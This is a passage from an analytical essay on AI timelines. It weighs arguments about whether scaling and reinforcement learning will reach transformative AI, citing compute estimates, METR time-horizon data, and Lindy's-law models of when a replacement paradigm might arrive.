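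Many AI researchers in the survey thought current AI was missing symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic instead of patterns learned from data. Among those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. The panel itself was not pessimistic about AI in general. In its chapter on embodied AI, it found no intrinsic obstacle to building agents that match or exceed people.

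### The price of reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made a more quantitative case about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Since 2024 developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

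Ord compared using more compute for reinforcement learning with using it to let the finished model think longer about each problem. OpenAI published charts of both for o1, its first reasoning model, using a contest for strong high-school mathematicians. A hundred times as much thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, which suggests that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. For o3, the next model, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate.

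He then converted increases in thinking into equivalent increases in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By earlier estimates, a thousandfold increase in thinking gives the same gain as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly what separated each GPT model from the next, up to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same gain, so one GPT-sized step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

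Developers could ignore this compute requirement while they used little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed the two stages using about the same amount of compute. From there, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by almost ten. Ord concluded that the field might have lost the ability to turn more training compute into more intelligence.

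Increasing Grok 4's reinforcement learning a millionfold would take about 2.5 × 10^32 FLOP, which would occupy all the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 for at least 500 years. Davidson's median estimate of the compute needed for AGI is about seven orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4's, measured by what 2020 algorithms would need. That gap equals three and a half GPT-sized steps. At a millionfold increase per step, closing it with reinforcement learning alone would take 21 orders of magnitude more compute.

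This argument supports claim (b) from the first section, that the requirement is finite but unaffordable. Accepting it would shift probability from ordinary requirements to ones that nobody can meet this century, and would lower a forecast for 2100 almost as much as concluding that current methods fail at every scale.

The calculation has two weak points. Its slope comes from a few charts of one kind of benchmark, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. It also treats the slope as fixed, although better algorithms could make reinforcement learning more efficient, as they have for pretraining. McCandlish's disclosure that recent Claude models came from modest training runs suggests that gains have not depended on millionfold increases in compute.

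### Learning on the job

A mediocre new employee may become indispensable within a year by learning on the job. A language model can read notes about its earlier work, but its parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the inability to learn continuously among the shortcomings in the AAAI report, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events.

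Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that such gaps persist because some brain functions strongly shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include lifelong learning, memory for events and monitoring one's own thinking. Written text reflects the results of these functions but contains little information about how they work, so training on more of it may not supply what is missing. Mineault and colleagues also think existing benchmarks mostly measure abilities that AI has already mastered. If so, rising scores are weak evidence that the gaps are closing.

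In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expect that the remaining work to reach AGI will be mostly ordinary research and engineering. They were responding to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had put AGI about a decade away. They count learning on the job as part of "current methods" because they think researchers could design it from what they already have.

If a company can cheaply retrain a model on each new kind of work, the result may be as useful as a model that learns by itself. This depends on how much experience the retraining takes, because a model that needs a million attempts to learn a task can't learn one that a company performs twice a year.

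Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, although he had treated this gap as a main reason to expect a longer wait.

### Byrnes's case for a different algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety through neuroscience, does not expect language models to scale to superintelligence. He thinks that human-like learning needs a different algorithm. When one phrase often follows another in a language model's training text, the model learns to produce the second phrase after the first, so observation turns directly into behaviour. People learn to predict others without automatically copying them. For example, a person who hears a friend say something odd may conclude that the friend is wrong. Byrnes doubts that adding more imitation to a brain-like system would help it understand more.

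He also points out that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person can learn to be an industrial designer without anyone developing a special version of the brain. An AI that learned the same way would not need separate research for each occupation.

Byrnes expects that once such a system does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go unnoticed for long, but he thinks some do. For example, nobody put wheels on suitcases until many years after it became possible.

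Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weak version of the new method would come before a strong one. He expected developers to combine the weak version with language models and run it on very large clusters long before it became efficient, so its effects would appear gradually. Byrnes had compared language models to the Go programs that preceded AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players. Greenblatt noted that those programs were fairly strong, so the comparison implies that language models will automate a good deal of human work before the new method overtakes them.

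If that is right, Byrnes could be correct about superintelligence even if current methods produce transformative AI, a lower bar. In mid-2025 he estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety disagreed with him, but he kept his view.

### The record to late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon, which is based on task length. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months.

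The doubling time has shortened throughout the dispute. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives about 210 days historically, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. The November 2026 figure is about 110 days. Greenblatt had thought that larger reinforcement learning runs might cause a sudden jump in 2025. He concluded that August that they hadn't, and progress then sped up without one.

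This allows a partial test of Ord's argument. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A doubling every 3.6 months is still a tenfold increase a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Ord had expected progress to come increasingly from models that think for longer, and time horizons don't show whether gains come from longer thinking or better training. The result is evidence against his prediction of slower progress, but weaker evidence about his estimate of how much compute reinforcement learning needs.

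Even people close to the measurements have struggled to forecast them. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and she thought her forecast was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 27 hours in November is close to her original median, though METR measured it on new, harder tasks.

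The time horizon estimates are less exact than they look. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, so the recent doublings reflect real gains. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take changes the doubling time by less than 10% but could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size would put the 27-hour estimate anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

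AI systems have also solved famous problems in mathematics and computer science. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given such a result a 60% chance by 2040. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic reported that an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input.

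Results like these are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only recombine what they have read. They also weaken the claim that human-level reasoning needs mostly symbolic techniques. Computers used explicit logic to check the proofs step by step, but learned models found them.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Reinforcement learning suits proofs and programs because a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But when they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

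METR found a similar gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the November update. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI dates the recent acceleration in AI capabilities to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

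AI's time horizons may also be shorter in everyday work inside AI companies than METR's data suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, OpenAI's internal horizon would lag the extrapolations by only about a year and a half. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did.

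The table sets the main predictions against the record.

| Who | Prediction | Record by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* | In March 2025: pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better tools for agents would all keep working through 2028 | All four still working |
| Ord | In October 2025: cheap gains from reinforcement learning would soon end, and progress from training compute would slow | No slowdown on checkable tasks |
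| Cotra | In January 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year | Up to 27 hours, on a harder set of tasks |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI does much better on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones | METR's tests of judgement agree |
| Byrnes | Language models will not scale to superintelligence | Not yet tested |

A sceptic can use this record to judge which kind of failure remains plausible. Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that current methods will reach transformative AI, a 25% chance that they stall early on every kind of task, and a 25% chance that they fail only on open-ended work. She thinks progress on checkable tasks as fast as that of 2025 and 2026 had a 20% chance if current methods stall early, and an 80% chance in either of the other two cases. After she updates on that progress, her probability that current methods never reach transformative AI falls from 50% to about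 38%.

She then accounts for the poor results on open-ended tasks. She thinks they had a 90% chance of occurring under either kind of failure, and a 60% chance if current methods will eventually work, since developers would solve the easily checked tasks first. Her probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI rises again, to 48%, close to where it started. The early stall now accounts for only 10 points of that, down from 25. The other 38 come from the possibility that training never extends to work without clear feedback.

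### Whether reasoning models still count as current methods

In 2020, the leading way to train a language model was to have it predict a very large amount of text. The best models of 2026 also receive a great deal of reinforcement learning and use far more computation on each answer. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that text prediction alone would never produce AGI may have been right, but nobody will find out, because developers no longer rely on it alone.

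Cotra and Davidson had allowed for some change of this kind. Davidson's requirement assumes that experts have two to five years to experiment with 2020 ideas, and reasoning models arrived four years later. The methods behind them were older than 2020, since AlphaStar had already combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Under that definition, reasoning models are a success for current methods, and they should lower the probability that scaling those methods never reaches transformative AI.

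If reinforcement learning counts as a new paradigm, its timing is evidence that new paradigms arrive quickly. According to Ord, growth in pretraining compute had stalled and reinforcement learning allowed scaling to continue, so the replacement arrived almost as soon as developers needed it. A sceptic who excludes every successful addition from "current approaches" can always assign a high probability to those approaches never reaching transformative AI, but that probability will have less and less effect on forecasts of when transformative AI arrives.

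The AAAI survey's date matters for the same reason. The first reasoning models already existed when it appeared in March 2025, but most of the progress from training them came later, so its respondents may have been judging systems closer to the chatbots of 2024 than to the agents of 2026.

### If current methods fail, how long is the wait?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that biological estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI were irrelevant. He expected researchers to find a method with quite different requirements by the time anyone could afford the amounts of compute in Cotra's report. Karnofsky replied that the report could still serve as a bound, because if present methods would be enough by a certain date, a better method could only bring transformative AI forward.

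The bound fails only if current methods fail and nobody has found a replacement. If q is the never probability and r(t) is the chance that a replacement exists by year t in the worlds where current methods fail, the chance of both is

q × (1 − r(t)).

Let G(t) again be the forecast for year t if current methods work, and assume that a replacement needs about as much compute as they would have. The full forecast is then

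F(t) = G(t) × [1 − q × (1 − r(t))].

This is the first section's formula with H(t) set to r(t) × G(t). The probability q that scaling never reaches transformative AI lowers the forecast by the fraction q × (1 − r(t)), which shrinks as r(t) grows.

Scott Alexander estimated r in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* in May 2026. He asks how far back researchers would have to go to reach the point where AI took the wrong turn. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects language models, so the idea he thinks AI lacks is about as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind those models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, wants to combine deep learning with something else, so his missing idea may be as large as deep learning itself, which Alexander dates to 2010.

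Alexander then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted A years will probably last about A more. The chance that the next comparable advance arrives within x years is

r = x / (x + A).

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives an even chance of a successor within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The same reasoning gives deep learning, at 16 years old, an even chance of a successor within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

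The next table uses the forecaster from the first section, who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2100 if current methods work. She gives a 50% chance that they never will. The third row goes back to the multi-layer perceptron, the early neural network that Alexander dates to 1967.

| Size of the missing idea | r by 2050 | Forecast for 2050 | r by 2100 | Forecast for 2100 |
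|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 73% | 43% | 89% | 85% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 60% | 40% | 82% | 82% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 29% | 32% | 56% | 70% |
| No replacement ever | 0% | 25% | 0% | 45% |

If nothing replaces scaling, a 50% probability that it never reaches transformative AI halves the forecasts for both 2050 and 2100. If the missing idea is as large as the transformer, the same 50% lowers the 2050 forecast by seven percentage points and the 2100 forecast by five. Even if the AAAI result is read as a 76% probability, the forecasts in that case fall by only about ten and seven points.

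Other estimates of r are similar. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave researchers a 60% chance of inventing the necessary algorithms by 2043, and Lindy's law gives a 65% chance of an idea as important as the transformer by then. The catch-all in Cotra's spreadsheet falls over time, which implies about 70% by 2100, a more cautious estimate than the first two rows.

The argument is much weaker for the next few years. By 2030, r is 31% for an idea the size of the transformer and 20% for one the size of deep learning. A 50% probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI then removes 35% to 40% of any forecast for 2030. Alexander is right that the need for a new paradigm doesn't push AGI into the distant future, but whether current methods are enough still matters a great deal for forecasts of AGI within four years.

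Lindy's law also predicts only that some comparable advance will arrive, and it might not be the one that AI lacks. If the next advance has a 50% chance of being the right one, r for 2050 falls from 73% to about 36%, ignoring any later advances, and the forecast in the first row falls from 43% to 34%. Researchers would also need time to develop a new method. Alexander thinks the delay would be short, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the chips now exist. A five-year delay would lower r only to 68% for 2050, but to zero for 2030.

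He goes further and suggests that if language models stall, developers will try the many proposals they already have and resume scaling after a few months. The arrival of reinforcement learning when pretraining slowed fits this account, but it is a single case, and reinforcement learning was a familiar technique that developers could add to existing models. If Byrnes is right about how people learn, the next technique may be harder to add.

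### Whether AI can find its own replacement

AI's contribution to research could raise r. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI now speeds up AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimates Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. All the forecasters in that update, from the AI Futures Project, now expect an AI system that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

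Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the doubled pace is taken at face value, the four years to 2030 would count as eight. For an idea the size of the transformer, the doubled pace would raise r from 31% to 47% and the chance by 2050 from 73% to 84%.

That adjustment assumes that AI speeds up the search for new paradigms as much as it speeds up the rest of development. Choosing a research direction is open-ended work, and the signs of success may take years to appear. Models did badly on this kind of task in METR's tests and in Kapoor and colleagues' trials. If the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks persists, it raises the chance that current methods fail and also slows the search for a replacement. A forecaster who thinks the gap is fundamental should therefore use both a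 higher q and a lower r. The forecast for 2050 is 38% with q at 60%, an idea the size of deep learning and the historical pace. It is 48% with q at 30%, an idea the size of the transformer and a doubled pace.

The formula also assumes that a replacement needs as much compute as current methods would have needed. Yudkowsky and Byrnes both expect it to need much less. If a method found by 2050 could run immediately on chips already available, H(t) would equal r(t), and the forecaster in the first row of the table would reach 61% by 2050, above the 50% she started with, so her doubts about current methods would have moved her expected date earlier.
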